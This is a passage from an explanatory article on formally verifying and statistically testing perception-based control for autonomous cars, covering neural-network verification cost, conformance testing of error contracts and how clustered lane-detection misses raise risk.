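The network itself adds to the computation. Hsieh and colleagues' optimisation program had to handle three cases for the Stanley controller: steering within its limit, at full left or at full right. In a typical small network, each internal unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. A network with 128 such units could have up to 2¹²⁸ cases, although solvers can rule out most of them.

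Faster methods avoid this by calculating a range that is certain to contain the policy's output, but the range can be much too wide. In the one-dimensional example without wind, a car that starts within 0.3 m of the centre, with a detection error of up to 0.2 m, must be within 0.21 m after 20 images. If the calculation keeps only separate ranges for position and steering, it includes cases where a car on the left steers further left, and the bound grows to 3.2 m. The proof would then fail even though the policy was safe. Better methods track how steering depends on position, but need more computation.

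### Does the error bound hold on new roads?

Even with a perfect proof about the policy, the conformance condition would still have to be tested. If a set of 11,108 independent images, the size of the TaxiNet set, contained no contract violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as 0.027% at 95% confidence. At 20 images per second, that rate would mean about 19 violations an hour.

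To show that violations occur less than once in 1,000 hours, engineers would need about 3,000 hours of driving without one. They would also need to measure the car's true position separately throughout. The result would apply only to similar roads and weather.

Hsieh and colleagues used simulated straight roads with two, four or six lanes, by day or at dawn. More readings fell inside the safe sets when they tested only two-lane roads, so even this modest variety affected how well the bound fitted. They did not test shadows, reflections or road repairs, which cut UFLD's score by about a quarter in earlier tests. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses part of this problem by rechecking its probabilistic guarantee on data from the setting where the system will be used. This can show that a guarantee no longer applies, but only after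 someone has collected the new data.

Miao and colleagues used a contract to work out which true states could have produced a detector's reading, then made the controller act on the riskiest of them. They tested this in 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which the original system, using LaneNet and the object detector YOLO, had become unsafe. The correction kept the car safe in 33 scenarios and added only 2.8% to the average completion time. They attribute the 12 failures to a lack of conformance, because the contracts, which were learned from data, didn't contain all of the detector's real errors.

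Choosing the riskiest state works well for following a car, since a shorter gap is always more dangerous. It is less helpful for lane keeping, where a reading of "centred" could come from a car near either line.

### The same 1% miss rate can mean very different risks

Because successive images look alike, misses often come in runs. Suppose a detector processes 20 images per second and finds no lane lines in 1% of them. The table compares misses that occur independently with misses that come in runs of 20. The drift is for the earlier dropout example, a car taking a bend of 500 m radius at 25 m/s, and includes how far the car keeps moving outwards after the lines return.

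| | Scattered misses | Runs of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed images per hour | 720 | 720 |
| Separate gaps per hour | About 710 | 36 |
| Length of a typical gap | 0.05 s | 1 s |
| Drift in the bend | 2 mm | 0.89 m |
| Crosses the line, with 0.735 m of room? | No | Yes |

A limit on the average miss rate does not guarantee safe driving, because misses can cluster. Suppose a detector processes 20 images per second and misses the lane in 1% of them. If the misses are independent, three in a row would occur about once every 14 hours and move the car about 2 cm. The chance that 20 given images in a row are all missed is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. If the misses instead come in one-second gaps, one occurs every 100 seconds on average. If the car spent 5% of its time in bends where a one-second gap makes it cross the line, it would cross almost twice an hour.

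A confusion matrix can't distinguish these two detectors, because both miss 1% of images. The same problem affects the run-time check in the TaxiNet study, which rejected 17.9% of images and stopped the aircraft after ten rejections in a row. If rejections are independent, the probability of ten in a row is about 1 in 30 million. But in fog, nine more rejections could easily follow the first.

Real runs of missed images also vary in length. If each missed image has a 95% chance of being followed by another, runs still average 20 images, but about 13% last longer than two seconds. With the growth rate used in the stability example, this detector fails the test even though it works 99% of the time, while the detector with scattered misses passes.

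A contract can account for this by limiting how long a failure lasts as well as how large an error is. In the bend above, a car that starts in the centre can tolerate a failure of about 0.9 seconds. If ordinary detection errors have already moved it 0.42 m towards the outside of the bend, it can tolerate only 0.6 seconds, or 11 images. Engineers would have to test the detector on continuous recordings, since separate images can't show whether it meets that limit.
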